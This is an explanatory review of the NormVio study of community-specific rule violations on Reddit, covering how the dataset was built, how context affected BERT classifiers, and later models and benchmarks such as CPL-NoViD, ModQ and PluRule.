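# Detecting Community-Specific Norm Violations on Reddit: The NormVio Study by Yulia Tsvetkov and Colleagues

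## What did the study collect, and which norms do people break?

NormVio is a dataset of about 52,000 English-language conversations from Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic-based communities called subreddits. Roughly two fifths of the conversations end with a comment that a volunteer moderator removed, and each removed comment is linked to the written rule the moderator cited. Chan Young Park, Julia Mendelsohn, David Jurgens, Yulia Tsvetkov and three coauthors at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Michigan and the University of Washington built the dataset to train programs that detect many kinds of rule-breaking, including kinds that don't involve insults. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), the researchers reported that such programs do better when they have information about the community. Putting the subreddit's name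 before a comment improved detection for all nine broad types of rule in the study.

### Rules and moderators on Reddit

Anyone can create a subreddit. The users who create and maintain a community are its moderators, and they set and enforce its rules, while Reddit's staff enforce a sitewide policy against content such as threats, harassment and spam, as Reddit (2023) explained in a report to the state of California. Users also wrote "Reddiquette", a list of 56 guidelines for good behaviour.

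Rules differ greatly between subreddits. The subreddit r/otterable, for example, requires every post to contain otters. In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) sampled 1,000 subreddits at random from 10,000 of the more active ones. They found written rules in 523 of them, about seven per subreddit, and only 3% of the 3,789 rules appeared word for word in more than one subreddit. The rules seemed to depend more on a subreddit's subject than on its size. Of the art subreddits, 85% had a rule about formatting and 56% had one about copyright. A rule about spoilers appeared in 44% of entertainment subreddits, and every drug-related subreddit restricted advertising.

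A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour, written or unwritten, so it is broader than a rule. For example, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) report in *The Internet’s Hidden Rules* that moderators of the question-and-answer subreddit r/AskReddit removed comments that used Wikipedia links to support an argument, although no written rule forbade this.

Reddit users posted more than two billion comments in 2020, far more than volunteer moderators can read. Moderators therefore rely on AutoModerator, a program that the Reddit user Chad Birch wrote to help moderate r/gaming and that Reddit adopted sitewide in 2015. It removes or flags whatever matches a moderator's list of words or text patterns. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others, and they found heavy reliance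 on the program. But AutoModerator handles context poorly. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) gives the example of a discussion of Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women, which a filter for obscene words would catch even though the remark was the subject of the discussion. Word lists also help little with a rule like "be civil", which people can break in clean language.

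Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, had been trying to improve on word lists for years, but mostly for hate speech, personal attacks and general toxicity. These violations are the most socially harmful. They were also convenient to study with the datasets of the time, which mostly held isolated texts without the preceding conversation or the community's rules. An annotator can often recognise a slur from the comment alone, but needs that context to tell whether a comment is off-topic.

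### How the dataset came together

Park and colleagues started with the 100,000 subreddits that had the most subscribers in April 2021. They used Reddit's API, which lets programs request data from the site, to collect each subreddit's list of moderators and each moderator's 500 most recent comments. From these they selected the replies that moderators had posted under removed comments, which often tell the user what was wrong. They kept a reply only if it gave the number of a rule ("this comment violates Rule 2") or repeated the exact wording of one of the subreddit's rules. With this strict filter, the researchers did not have to guess a moderator's reasons.

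Reddit blanks out the text of removed comments, so Park and colleagues looked up the originals in Pushshift, a third-party archive of Reddit data. They recovered 20,137 comments. The archive had no copy of another 20,727, slightly more than half of the removals that had passed the filter. The researchers could not use these conversations for detection, but they released them anyway because a program that predicts violations from the conversation so far does not need the offending comment. They do not compare the recovered comments with the lost ones, so some kinds of violation may be missing more often than others.

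The study then matched each removed comment with up to two control comments from the same post, chosen from conversations of similar length that moderators had left alone, for a total of 31,875 controls. Because a control shares its post with the removed comment, a program cannot score well just by learning which topics or communities attract removals. However, removed comments make up 39% of the dataset, a much larger share than among the comments people post on Reddit.

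The finished dataset covers 3,234 subreddits, about 3% of those the researchers searched, with 24,916 rules and 29,841 moderators. Many of the other subreddits probably had no rules to cite, since a classifier that Fiesler and colleagues ran on 100,000 subreddits in 2017 found rules in only 23,752. The average subreddit in NormVio has 7.7 rules and about six removed comments.

### Sorting the rules into types

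Moderators wrote the nearly 25,000 rules in their own words, and there are too many to compare one by one. Park and colleagues therefore used 24 categories developed by Fiesler's group. Three members of that group had read 300 rules from popular subreddits, proposed categories independently, and discussed their differences until they agreed on a final set. A rule can belong to several categories. The otter rule, for example, is "off-topic" because it restricts what posts may be about, and "prescriptive" because it tells people what to do rather than what to avoid.

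Park and colleagues dropped three of the 24 categories. "Prescriptive" and "restrictive" describe how a rule is phrased, and "content/behavior" was too broad to be useful. They report that "content/behavior" covers over 90% of the coded rules, but in Fiesler's figures it covers 72% of the rules, and 97% of the subreddits with rules have at least one such rule. For each of the remaining 21 categories, Park and colleagues used the language model BERT to train a classifier on the 3,789 hand-coded rules to decide whether a rule belongs in it.

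They measured the classifiers by macro F1, which they also use for everything that follows. Suppose that 20 comments out of 100 break a rule, and that a program flags 25 comments, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 15/25 or 0.60. Its recall, the share of violations that it catches, is 15/20 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

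The same calculation for the harmless comments gives 0.90, because the program leaves 75 comments alone and 70 of those are among the 80 harmless ones. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two results, about 0.785, or 78.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. A program that flags nothing would be right about 80 of the 100 comments, but its macro F1 would be only 44 because it scores zero on violations.

The 21 rule classifiers had an average F1 of 75.3. The best, for trolling, reached 96.0, and the worst, for "personal army" (rules against recruiting other users to gang up on someone), reached 43.2. Scarce examples explain only some of the gap, since Fiesler's group had coded just 59 trolling rules and 41 personal-army rules. Perhaps trolling rules are easier to recognize because they nearly always contain the word. The classifier for low-quality content also scored low, at 45.6. Both the personal-army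 and low-quality-content labels are so rare that a classifier that never used them would get a macro F1 of almost 50. Either these two classifiers did worse than that, or the published figures are F1 for the "yes" answers alone. In both cases, their labels deserve little trust.

People find the job hard too. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) had three coders sort a sample of subreddit rules into 12 similar categories. The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.65, where 1 would be perfect.

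Park and colleagues used the classifiers to label 183,000 rules from the 100,000 subreddits. They gave each removed comment the type of the rule its moderator cited, so if a rule is mislabelled, so is every comment removed under it. Because some categories had few violations, the researchers merged the 21 categories into nine rule types, which their detection models use.

| Rule type | Categories it combines | Example rule |
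|---|---|---|
| Incivility | Personality | "Be civil" |
| Harassment | Harassment, doxxing (publishing private information) | "Don't harass others" |
| Hate speech | Hate speech | "No racism, sexism" |
| Trolling | Trolling, personal army | "No trolls or bots" |
| Spam | Spam, reposting, copyright | "No excessive posting" |
| Content | Spoilers, NSFW (sexual or graphic material), low-quality content | "No low-quality posts" |
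| Format | Links, images, format | "Use the correct tags" |
| Off-topic | Politics, off-topic | "Only relevant posts" |
| Meta-rules | Voting, moderation enforcement, Reddiquette | "No Downvoting" |

The published grouping covers 20 of the 21 categories and omits advertising without explanation. Park and colleagues were mainly interested in abusive language, so they deliberately kept several kinds of abuse separate but combined voting, enforcement and Reddiquette.

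### Which rules people break

The rules are spread fairly evenly across the nine types, and a large proportion concern format or content. Similarly, in Fiesler's hand-coded sample, 14% of rules cover formatting and 10% cover links, compared with 4% for harassment and 3% for hate speech. Removals are more heavily concentrated on abusive language, especially incivility and harassment. Hate speech, the violation that language researchers had studied most, accounts for a small minority of removals.

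Park and colleagues stress that incivility and hate speech together make up only 55% of removed comments, and they take this as evidence that a toxicity detector covers just part of a moderator's work. The conclusion is sound, but the other 45% includes harassment and trolling, which are also abusive, so fewer than 45% of removals are unrelated to abuse.

Spam tends to come early in a conversation, while harassment, incivility and trolling come later. On average, about half a message separates spam from the original post. At least half of spam removals therefore hit the post itself or a direct reply, which leaves almost no earlier conversation for a program to use in forecasting spam. Harassment also comes later than hate speech, though both are abusive. Park and colleagues suggest that harassers and trolls are deliberately subtle to keep moderators from stepping in. The same averages would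 also fit a simpler explanation, that most quarrels take a few replies to turn personal.

Their statement that "in practice, most rules are not enforced" also goes beyond the data. They never count how many of the 24,916 rules had a matching removal, and a count would not settle much. With about six recovered removals and nearly eight rules per subreddit, some rules would have no recovered removals even if moderators enforced all of them. The study searches only moderators' last 500 comments, so it misses older removals, and it cannot detect a removal when the moderator leaves no comment. It is also possible that nobody breaks some of the rules. Chandrasekharan and colleagues use the term "passive norm" for an expectation that moderators have never needed to enforce. NormVio does support the more modest finding that violations are concentrated in fewer types than rules are.

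Chandrasekharan's group recorded public Reddit comments as people posted them between May 2016 and March 2017, then checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. After cleaning, they had 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits. The collection has an advantage over NormVio because it includes silent removals and those made by AutoModerator, but it contains no reasons for the removals.

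To recover the reasons, they trained a separate classifier for each subreddit to predict what its moderators would remove, and then ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment. In effect they were asking what each community would have done had the comment appeared there. Three annotators read samples of the results and put names to the norms, which fall into three groups:

- Eight macro norms hold nearly everywhere. At least 96 of the 100 classifiers agreed on removing the comments in question, which included racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks and abuse of moderators.
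- There are 21 meso norms, which hold within clusters of subreddits with similar moderation. One cluster, which includes r/science and r/AskHistorians, removes attempts at jokes. Others remove comments that only say thank you.
- The 15 micro norms belong to four subreddits that resembled no others. On r/askscience, moderators remove people's high-school-level theories.

Surprisingly, the norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants came out as a meso norm, specific to a cluster of three subreddits for videos and pictures. But these findings come from classifiers with an average F1 of 71.4, and the annotators could not identify the norm in 32 of the 100 topics they examined, so a norm that appears to be missing may have gone undetected.

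The macro norms match the most common types in NormVio fairly well, but the more local norms fit badly. For example, NormVio would include a subreddit's dislike of thank-you comments only if the moderators had written it down, and it would then count as "content" or "off-topic". This leaves a large gap, because Chandrasekharan and colleagues report that most of the norms they found do not overlap with any written rule.

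### Objections to the sample

NormVio contains only removals that a moderator publicly explained by citing a rule, and these may not be typical. Moderators might take more trouble to explain a borderline removal to a regular member than an obvious one to a spammer. In pilot work, Park and colleagues compared moderators' comments that named a rule with comments from which the researchers had to infer the rule, and found a "near-identical distribution of violation types". This suggests that selecting comments that name a rule did not skew the sample much, though they publish no figures from the pilot. The comparison can't show whether silent removals differ, because both groups consisted of removals that moderators had commented on.

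The researchers also concede that moderators' biases determine which comments count as violations, and that some control comments probably broke a rule without anyone noticing. They argue that no one person's habits dominate because the data covers thousands of subreddits with separate moderation teams. This addresses individual quirks but not biases that most moderators share. They propose testing models on comments judged by moderators whose decisions were not in the training data, which would at least show how far a model has learned particular people's habits. A separate problem is that moderators might disagree with each other about the same comment, and later work has measured how often they agree.

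The nine types are also coarse. "No spoilers" and "no low-quality posts" both count as "content", although a program would need quite different knowledge to apply them. Park and colleagues say the finer categories had too few examples to train on, but they include the 21-category labels in the data. The borders between types are also unclear. When Van Koevering and colleagues used an algorithm to group 25,000 rules by similarity of wording, harassment and hate speech came out close together, and the researchers kept them separate on theoretical grounds. In NormVio, the same insult can count as incivility in one subreddit and harassment in another, depending on which rule the moderator could cite.

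The dataset is also a snapshot from around 2021. Van Koevering and colleagues followed the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 and found that rulebooks expand easily and seldom shrink. Relative to their number, rules about enforcement changed most, and rules on civility, harassment and staying on topic changed least, so NormVio's most common violations are probably the least outdated.

### Privacy and access to the data

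People whose comments a moderator took down may not want them in a research dataset, so Park and colleagues released only post and comment IDs. They also anonymised usernames and lightly paraphrased the examples in their paper. To retrieve the text, researchers run a script that requests each ID from Reddit and Pushshift, which Park and colleagues estimate takes 20 to 30 hours. If a user has had a comment deleted from Pushshift, it will be missing from every later copy of NormVio. This safeguard depended on Pushshift acting on deletion requests, and the blog post *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* describes the archive as slow to do so.

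In April 2023, Reddit announced a paid tier for its API. AI developers were using Reddit conversations to train language models, and Fortune (2023) reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, did not want to give the value of those conversations to some of the world's largest companies for free. Thousands of subreddits went dark in protest that June, partly out of concern about moderation tools, according to Associated Press' *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023). Reddit also cut off Pushshift. Under the terms in Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access*, only registered Reddit moderators may now use the archive, and only for moderation.

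Researchers have had little success with alternatives to Pushshift. Reddit left a request from Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab unanswered for months, until the lab found a personal contact at the company, according to an article in Fast Company Middle East. At a conference in October 2025, the researcher Ari Stillman said that Reddit had promised a programme for researchers and not delivered it, according to notes by Snurb (2025), in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*. The API still works for people with an approved account, as NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit* confirms, and would return any control comment that is still online. For a comment that a moderator took down, Reddit supplies only the word "removed" in place of the text. Without access to Pushshift, a researcher who follows the published instructions today can rebuild much of the control set but none of the violations.

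## Does knowing the community help a model spot violations?

Moderators of r/Windows10, a subreddit about Microsoft's operating system, removed the comment "Linux rules :)" as trolling, though praise for a rival system would go unnoticed on most of Reddit. Park and colleagues open their paper with this comment and another, removed for incivility, whose writer had exclaimed "HA!" at 6:30 in the morning while reading something. The second comment looks innocent on its own, but the message above it was about a man who caught COVID-19 after calling it "not a real pandemic".

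The text of these comments alone gives a program little basis for flagging either one. It would also need information about the community to interpret the Linux comment and the conversation history to interpret the laugh. The researchers built two families of models to measure how much each kind of context helps.

### One classifier for each rule type

A type-based model predicts whether a comment breaks a single type of rule, such as a harassment rule. The researchers trained nine of these classifiers separately, because a comment can break rules of several types at once. Each classifier starts from a version of BERT already trained on conversational text. BERT turns the comment into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small network on top converts those numbers into a yes or a no.

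Park and colleagues trained every classifier with four different inputs:

- the comment alone
- the comment with its conversation history
- the comment with community information, which is simply the subreddit's name in front of the text, as in "r/AskReddit ask anything!"
- the comment with both

For the versions with history, BERT encodes the original post and each comment separately. A recurrent network then processes these encodings in order, updating a running summary after each one. The classifier bases its answer on the summary after the final comment. The recurrent network adds about 7 million adjustable parameters to the model's 109 million.

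The classifier gets only the subreddit's name, with no description of the community or list of its rules. Apart from what BERT already associates with a word like "Windows", it can learn what is special about a community only from training comments that carry the same name.

### A model that takes the rule as input

The text-based model takes a comment and the full wording of one rule, and predicts whether the comment breaks that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, a single model can cover all nine types. It can also show a user which local rule a comment broke, such as "Rule 2: No Racial Slurs", whereas a type-based model could only flag possible hate speech. Park and colleagues call this task "explaining" a violation, though the model only names the rule.

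The model learns from pairs of comments and rules. A positive pair joins a removed comment to a rule that the moderator cited, so a comment that broke several rules yields several positive pairs. The researchers made negative pairs in two ways. They paired each control comment with the rule that the removed comment from the same post had broken, and they paired removed comments with a randomly chosen wrong rule from the same subreddit, such as "Here's my referral code!" with "No Politics". Without the second kind of negative pair, the model could ignore the rule and learn only which comments look bad.

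Some of the negative pairs are probably mislabeled. If an insult breaks both a civility rule and a harassment rule but the moderator cites only civility, the pair with the harassment rule is still labeled negative.

Testing works differently, because a moderator looking at a new comment does not know which rule it might break. The researchers therefore paired every test comment with every rule of its subreddit. In a subreddit with eight rules, a removed comment typically yields one positive pair and seven negative ones, and a control comment yields eight negative ones. A type-based classifier makes only one prediction per comment. The two families are scored on different sets of predictions, so a higher score for one would not mean that it is better.

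Park and colleagues also say that the text-based model can generalise to rules it has never seen. This is plausible because the model accepts any text as a rule, but they report no experiment testing it on rules held out of training.

### How the models scored

The researchers randomly split the removed comments into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, and put each control comment in the same part as the removed comment it was matched with. This gave 5,131 test comments, of which moderators had removed 2,014. The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the scores.

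The researchers compared the models with three baselines. One always gives the more common answer. Another uses the Perspective API, Google's service for scoring toxicity, and flags any comment that scores above a threshold the researchers tuned for each rule type. The third, "IncivilHate", is a model they trained only on incivility and hate speech violations, to represent the usual focus of research on abusive language.

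Perspective missed 853 of the 2,014 violations, or 42%, and flagged 609 of the 3,117 control comments. IncivilHate missed 680 violations, or 34%, and flagged 359 controls. Despite its narrow training, IncivilHate must have caught a fair number of violations other than incivility and hate speech, because those two types make up about 55% of removals and it caught 66% of all violations. Many of the others were probably harassment and trolling, which often involve insults too. Park and colleagues do not publish the same count for their own models, so it is unclear how many violations their best model would miss.

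Their best model reached an average macro F1 of 78.64 across the nine rule types. They call this "a 50% improvement over context-insensitive baselines" in one place and nearly 50% in another. This figure probably compares the model with Perspective, so it doesn't show that context alone improved the scores by half. He, May and Lerman (2023), in *CPL-NoViD*, report an average of 52.6 for Perspective on NormVio, and 78.64 is 49.5% higher. A baseline that always gives the more common answer must score a little under 50, which would make the improvement about 60%. The comparison with Perspective is an inference, because the 2021 paper shows the averages only as bars in a chart, and He and colleagues seem to calculate some scores differently. They give the more-common-answer baseline 62.6, which is impossible for a macro F1.

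The comparison with Perspective mixes the effect of context with the effect of training. The researchers trained their own models on tens of thousands of NormVio comments but adjusted only the threshold for Perspective, which is designed to detect toxicity, not violations such as a badly formatted link. Isolating the effect of context requires comparing their models that use context with the version that receives only the comment.

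The gain over the comment-only model is smaller. On incivility, the most common violation, that model did about as well as Perspective and IncivilHate, and adding community information improved results by 8.0 points. The gain was largest for harassment, where the published counts of right and wrong answers give a macro F1 of 57.7 for the comment-only model and 86.2 with the subreddit's name, a relative gain of 49%. Since the other eight types gained less, the average gain should be below 49%, perhaps well below.

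Conversation history helped models detect violations of format and content rules, made little difference for incivility and harassment, and tended to lower scores on rare types such as trolling and meta-rules. Models given both the history and the subreddit's name were not reliably better than models given the name alone. Park and colleagues suspect that the rare types had too few examples to train the extra parameters of the recurrent network. If so, the poor results come from the data and the model's design, and are weak evidence about whether earlier messages help someone judge a comment.

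For the text-based models, context made little difference. The researchers suggest that the wording of the rule already settles many of the ambiguous cases. However, they tested only three versions: rule alone, rule with history, and rule with history and community. No version added the subreddit's name without the history, so the drawbacks of the recurrent network could hide a small benefit from the name.

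### Which mistakes the context corrected

Park and colleagues looked more closely at harassment, where community information helped most, and at format, where history helped most. This table gives macro F1 scores calculated from their counts.

| Rule type | Input | Violations caught | False alarms | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Comment alone | 39 of 205 | 171 | 57.7 |
| Harassment | With subreddit's name | 144 of 205 | 43 | 86.2 |
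| Format | Comment alone | 45 of 190 | 75 | 63.4 |
| Format | With history | 65 of 190 | 31 | 71.9 |

A model can have a fairly high macro F1 and still miss many violations. The format model with history scores 71.9 but catches only about a third of the format violations. It correctly classified nearly all of the 4,941 test comments that broke no format rule, which raised its score.

Adding the subreddit's name reduced the model's false alarms for harassment from 171 to 43. It corrected 154 and introduced 26 new ones. But 106 of the 154 comments that the model no longer flagged as harassment were incivility violations, all of which moderators had removed. The comment-only model had put them under the wrong type.

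One of them comes from r/classicwow, a subreddit for an older version of the game World of Warcraft. A user declared a game dead to nearly everyone and told another user to "get over it you stupid idiot". A moderator removed the comment under Rule 2, "Be civil and respectful", and added that users must not "attack or harass" each other. The comment-only model labelled the insult harassment, which is reasonable and close to the moderator's own words. This counted as a mistake because NormVio's label for Rule 2 violations is incivility. When the subreddit's name was included, the model switched to the correct label.

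Park and colleagues speculate that the model had learned which rules each community has. None of r/classicwow's eight rules falls under harassment, so its moderators use the civility rule for harassment as well. A model trained on enough comments from r/classicwow can learn that "harassment" is never the right answer there. According to He and colleagues, r/classicwow supplies 2.1% of the dataset, or roughly 1,100 conversations, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from.

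The same explanation could account for many of the 105 additional harassment violations that the model detected, although the researchers do not analyse them. In some subreddits, moderators cite a rule against harassment for ordinary insults. Without the subreddit's name, a model has no basis for classifying such an insult as harassment rather than incivility.

Conversation history helped the model correct similar errors. In one example, a user posted the update "I found it!" with a link for anyone who needed it. Judged alone, the comment might break a format rule about outside links or a spam rule about promoting products. The previous message was a question about where to buy the item, and Park and colleagues conclude that the user was replying to their own post to promote it. The moderator had cited a rule against merchandise and spam. Among the comments that the model wrongly flagged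 as format violations without the history but classified correctly with it, spam was the most common true type, so here too the context often helped the model choose between two reasons for removing a comment.

### Local labels or local standards?

Community information could help a model in two ways. The model might learn local standards, such as which comments a community removes that others would leave up. The Linux comment on r/Windows10 looks like an example. Or it might learn local labels, which are the rules a community's moderators cite, when several overlap, for a comment that almost any community would remove. The insult on r/classicwow is an example.

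An invented example shows how much a model's score could rise just from knowing which label each community uses. Two subreddits each have 100 insults and 200 harmless control comments. The insults are equally rude in both, and both communities remove every one. The only difference is that the moderators of subreddit A cite "Be civil", while those of subreddit B cite "Don't harass others". If a harassment classifier recognises insults perfectly but does not receive the subreddit's name, it might flag all 200 insults. Half of those flags would be wrong, because the insults from A count as incivility. Its F1 would be 67 for harassment and 89 for everything else, so its macro F1 would be about 78. With the name, it could flag only the insults from B and score 100.

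The score rises by 22 points, although the two communities have identical standards. This increase would not help a moderator who only wanted to know which comments to remove, because the classifier could already tell every insult from every harmless comment.

NormVio's design makes this kind of learning easy. Its method of matching controls by post comes from *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019), a paper on predicting when a conversation will turn hostile. With these controls, the subreddit's name alone is of little use for predicting whether moderators removed a comment. But the matching does not balance the rule types. A subreddit without a harassment rule has no harassment violations in the data, so a classifier can use the name to rule out harassment for every comment posted there.

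Part of the gain from community information may therefore come from local labels. This is an inference from the study's design and error analysis, and Park and colleagues do not report how much of the gain comes from them. Even with same-post controls, a model could still learn local standards, such as that praise for Linux leads to removal only on r/Windows10, because that pattern depends on the combination of the subreddit's name and the text. But such exceptions take many examples to learn, and the average subreddit in NormVio has only about six removed comments. Learning which rule a team of moderators usually cites may take only a few examples.

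Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied datasets written by paid workers. They added an identifier for each example's writer to the start of BERT's input, much as Park's group did with subreddit names. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, for instance from 52.2 to 56.4 on a set of science questions, even though the writer's identity has no bearing on the right answer. On the same dataset, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points when the test questions came from workers whose writing the model had never seen. NormVio's random split puts comments from the same subreddits in both training and test data, so the 2021 scores do not show how well the models would do in a new community.

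Context helped little in the text-based models, whose input includes a particular rule, so they don't have to infer which rule type the moderators prefer. This suggests that the subreddit's name had mainly conveyed that preference, since information about how strictly a community interprets "be civil" should have remained useful. But subreddits seldom share a rule word for word, so a rule's wording can also identify the community. The text-based models may therefore already have had most of the information in the name.

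Learning local labels can help a tool that drafts removal notices, because each notice should cite a rule the community has. Park and colleagues present the r/classicwow correction as grounding the model in the community's own norms. But the choice between incivility and harassment hardly matters for a tool that sends suspicious comments to a moderator.

Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. One would merge the nine types into a single question, whether moderators removed the comment, and measure how much the subreddit's name still helps. The other would present identical comments under different subreddits' names and compare the model's answers with those subreddits' moderation decisions. The 2021 study reports neither, and outsiders cannot simply rerun its models because Park and colleagues' repository lists the training code as "To Be added". Kim, Beniwal and colleagues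 (2025) provide some evidence that communities matter for removal itself. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, they predicted removals on a different Reddit dataset without any rule types. BERT models trained for individual subreddits reached an F1 of 0.81, against 0.73 for one trained on pooled comments. The researchers also scored the same phrases with each subreddit's model and found large differences between communities.

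## How well have later models done on the same problem?

Since 2021, researchers have moved from checking a comment against one rule, or one type of rule, to choosing among all of a community's rules. This is closer to what moderators do, but it makes the newer scores hard to compare with the older ones.

### From one rule to the whole list

Zihao He and colleagues released their model CPL-NoViD in 2023 and published it in 2024. It puts the subreddit's name, one rule and the conversation into a single prompt, which ends by asking whether the last comment breaks the rule. The language model T5, trained on NormVio, answers yes or no. CPL-NoViD averaged an F1 of 78.2 across the nine rule types, against 76.5 for the 2021 design. Most of the gain seems to come from T5, because the 2021 design scored 77.8 when the researchers only replaced BERT with T5.

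They also left each of four large communities out of training and tested the model on it. Micro F1 scores ranged from 65.7 on r/LabourUK to 82.6 on r/classicwow. Micro F1 pools all decisions instead of giving each class equal weight, so comparing these scores with 78.2 would not show how much a model's performance drops in an unfamiliar community.

Conversation history raised CPL-NoViD's score from 75.9 to 78.2. It matters much more in live-stream chat, where 70% of comments have fewer than four words. In *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2023), including NormVio's first author, Chan Young Park, collected 4,583 comments that Twitch moderators had acted against. Three annotators tried to work out which rule each comment broke. They could not identify a reason in 33% of cases when they saw only the comment. This fell to 9% when they also saw the previous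 two minutes of chat, and adding the video made little further difference. Suitable context also improved detection models' performance by 35%.

CPL-NoViD's test gives the model the rule to check, either the one the moderator cited or, for a control comment, the one that the matching removed comment broke. This simplifies a moderator's task, which includes finding the rule. *Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025; published in conference proceedings in 2026) therefore introduced ModQ, which receives the comment and a list of the community's rules. One version, ModQ-Select, scores the comment against each rule and picks the best match. The other, ModQ-Extract, treats the rules as one text and marks the passage that applies. Both start from a conversational version of BERT, as the 2021 classifiers did.

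The researchers trained and tested ModQ on NormVio and on 40,534 comments from Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums similar to Reddit. Lemmy publishes complete moderation logs, so they did not have to rely on moderators' public replies, but they could still use only removals with a stated reason. They also retested the older models. This table gives macro F1 scores. The averages over the nine rule types were calculated from their published results.

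| Model | Reddit, nine rule types | Reddit, removed or not | Lemmy, nine rule types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 classifiers with community's name | 79 | 85 | 85 |
| CPL-NoViD, without history | 71 | 53 | 82 |
| ModQ-Extract | 83 | 83 | 84 |
| ModQ-Select | 83 | 86 | 86 |

The 2021 classifiers did about as well as Park and colleagues had reported. CPL-NoViD did much worse on Reddit once it had to consider every rule on the list. ModQ-Select beat the 2021 classifiers by about four points at identifying rule types, but by only one at predicting whether moderators had removed a comment. The removal task would help separate local standards from local labels. The 2021 classifiers' score of 85 on that task suggests that they can both recognise removals and sort them into types. But Samory and colleagues did not run the classifiers without the subreddit's name, so the name's contribution to that score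 is unknown.

The Reddit results also depend on incomplete rule lists. Because of Reddit's API restrictions, the researchers could not retrieve every subreddit's full rules, so they rebuilt each list from the rules that appear in NormVio. The lists average three rules per comment, while the average subreddit in NormVio has 7.7. Shorter lists make choosing a rule easier, and where NormVio has only one violation from a subreddit, the list may contain only the correct rule.

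The Lemmy test is probably also easier because its unremoved comments come from the same communities as the removed ones, but not from the same posts. A model can therefore score higher by learning which topics attract removals. Even a simple classifier based on word counts averaged 79 on this test.

Samory and colleagues also held 20 Lemmy communities and 20 rules out of training. Every model did worse on them, but ModQ still outperformed the older models in nearly every category. This somewhat supports Park and colleagues' untested suggestion that a model given the rules can handle new ones.

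### A multiple-choice test for general-purpose models

In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested language models without training them on moderation decisions. Their benchmark, released in May 2026, contains 13,371 pairs of comments from 1,989 subreddits in nine languages. In each pair, a moderator replied to one comment and cited a rule. The other comment comes from the same post and got no such reply. For each comment, the model chooses from all of the subreddit's rules and "No rules broken".

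To build the pairs, the researchers compared about nine million moderator comments with the subreddits' current rules and kept those whose wording closely matched a rule. They discarded any comment that resembled two rules and used a language model to check the rest. They preferred compliant comments that were unpopular and close by in the same discussion, which makes them harder to tell apart from the violations. They dropped cases where the archive no longer had the text. Serious offences are often removed without a public explanation, so PluRule probably leans towards milder violations.

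One example comes from r/santamonica, a subreddit about the Californian city. In an argument over a hotel redevelopment, a user told another "You must work for Dell" and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills just because they disagree, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the rule "Respect other redditors" because of the insult.

The benchmark counts this answer as a complete miss, although GPT-5.2 recognised that the comment broke a rule. The insult on r/classicwow raised a similar problem for the 2021 models. In GPT-5.2's case, though, the wording of the rules supports the moderator's choice, because the civility rule protects other users of the subreddit and the insult was aimed at Dell.

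GPT-5.2 answered 57.7% of the questions correctly. Always answering "No rules broken" would score 50%, and Kachwala and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as only slightly better than this trivial baseline, which somewhat understates its performance. The baseline catches no violations, whereas GPT-5.2 picked the right rule for 43% of them. Random guessing among the eight options would score about 12%. When the researchers counted violations twice as heavily as compliant comments, GPT-5.2's lead over the baseline grew from 8 points to 20. However, it wrongly flagged 28% of the compliant comments. The open-weight Qwen models in the study scored between 45% and 52% when given all the available context.

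GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.7% when it was also given the earlier comments, the original post and labels for who was speaking. Images did not help. Even the "comment only" version included the subreddit's description and rules, so the gain shows the value of the conversation, and the experiment did not test how much community information helps.

Accuracy was 69% for civility rules and 63% for self-promotion, but 44% for relevance and 43% for low effort. Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models may have learned universal standards in training but not local ones. The evidence for this is thin, because accuracy was only weakly correlated with how widespread a kind of rule was, and the correlation was statistically significant for only one model. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, list only 21 low-effort pairs in the test set,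 against 467 for civility, so the 43% is a rough estimate. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that an insult is usually visible in the comment itself, while recognising a repost requires knowing what people posted before.

### Why 57.7% is not a fall from 78

These numbers don't show that GPT-5.2 did worse than the 2021 models. Each 2021 classifier answered a yes-or-no question about one type of rule, while GPT-5.2 had to pick one of about eight options. The 2021 classifiers were also trained on tens of thousands of NormVio comments, many from the subreddits in the test, while GPT-5.2 had only the instructions, the rules and the context.

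The studies also use different metrics. The 2021 format classifier that used conversation history reached a macro F1 of 71.9 while missing two thirds of the format violations, because other comments vastly outnumbered the violations. In a test with equal numbers of violations and other comments, it would be right only about 67% of the time. A direct comparison would require running GPT-5.2 on NormVio or training a classifier such as ModQ on PluRule, and none of these studies did either.

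The 57.7% figure also isn't the limit for current models. OpenAI has since released newer ones, although Mazzoni and Failla's October 2026 paper still used the published GPT-5.2 scores for comparison. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5, on the social network Bluesky. It used Bluesky's sitewide policy, so its results don't show how well these models handle local rules.

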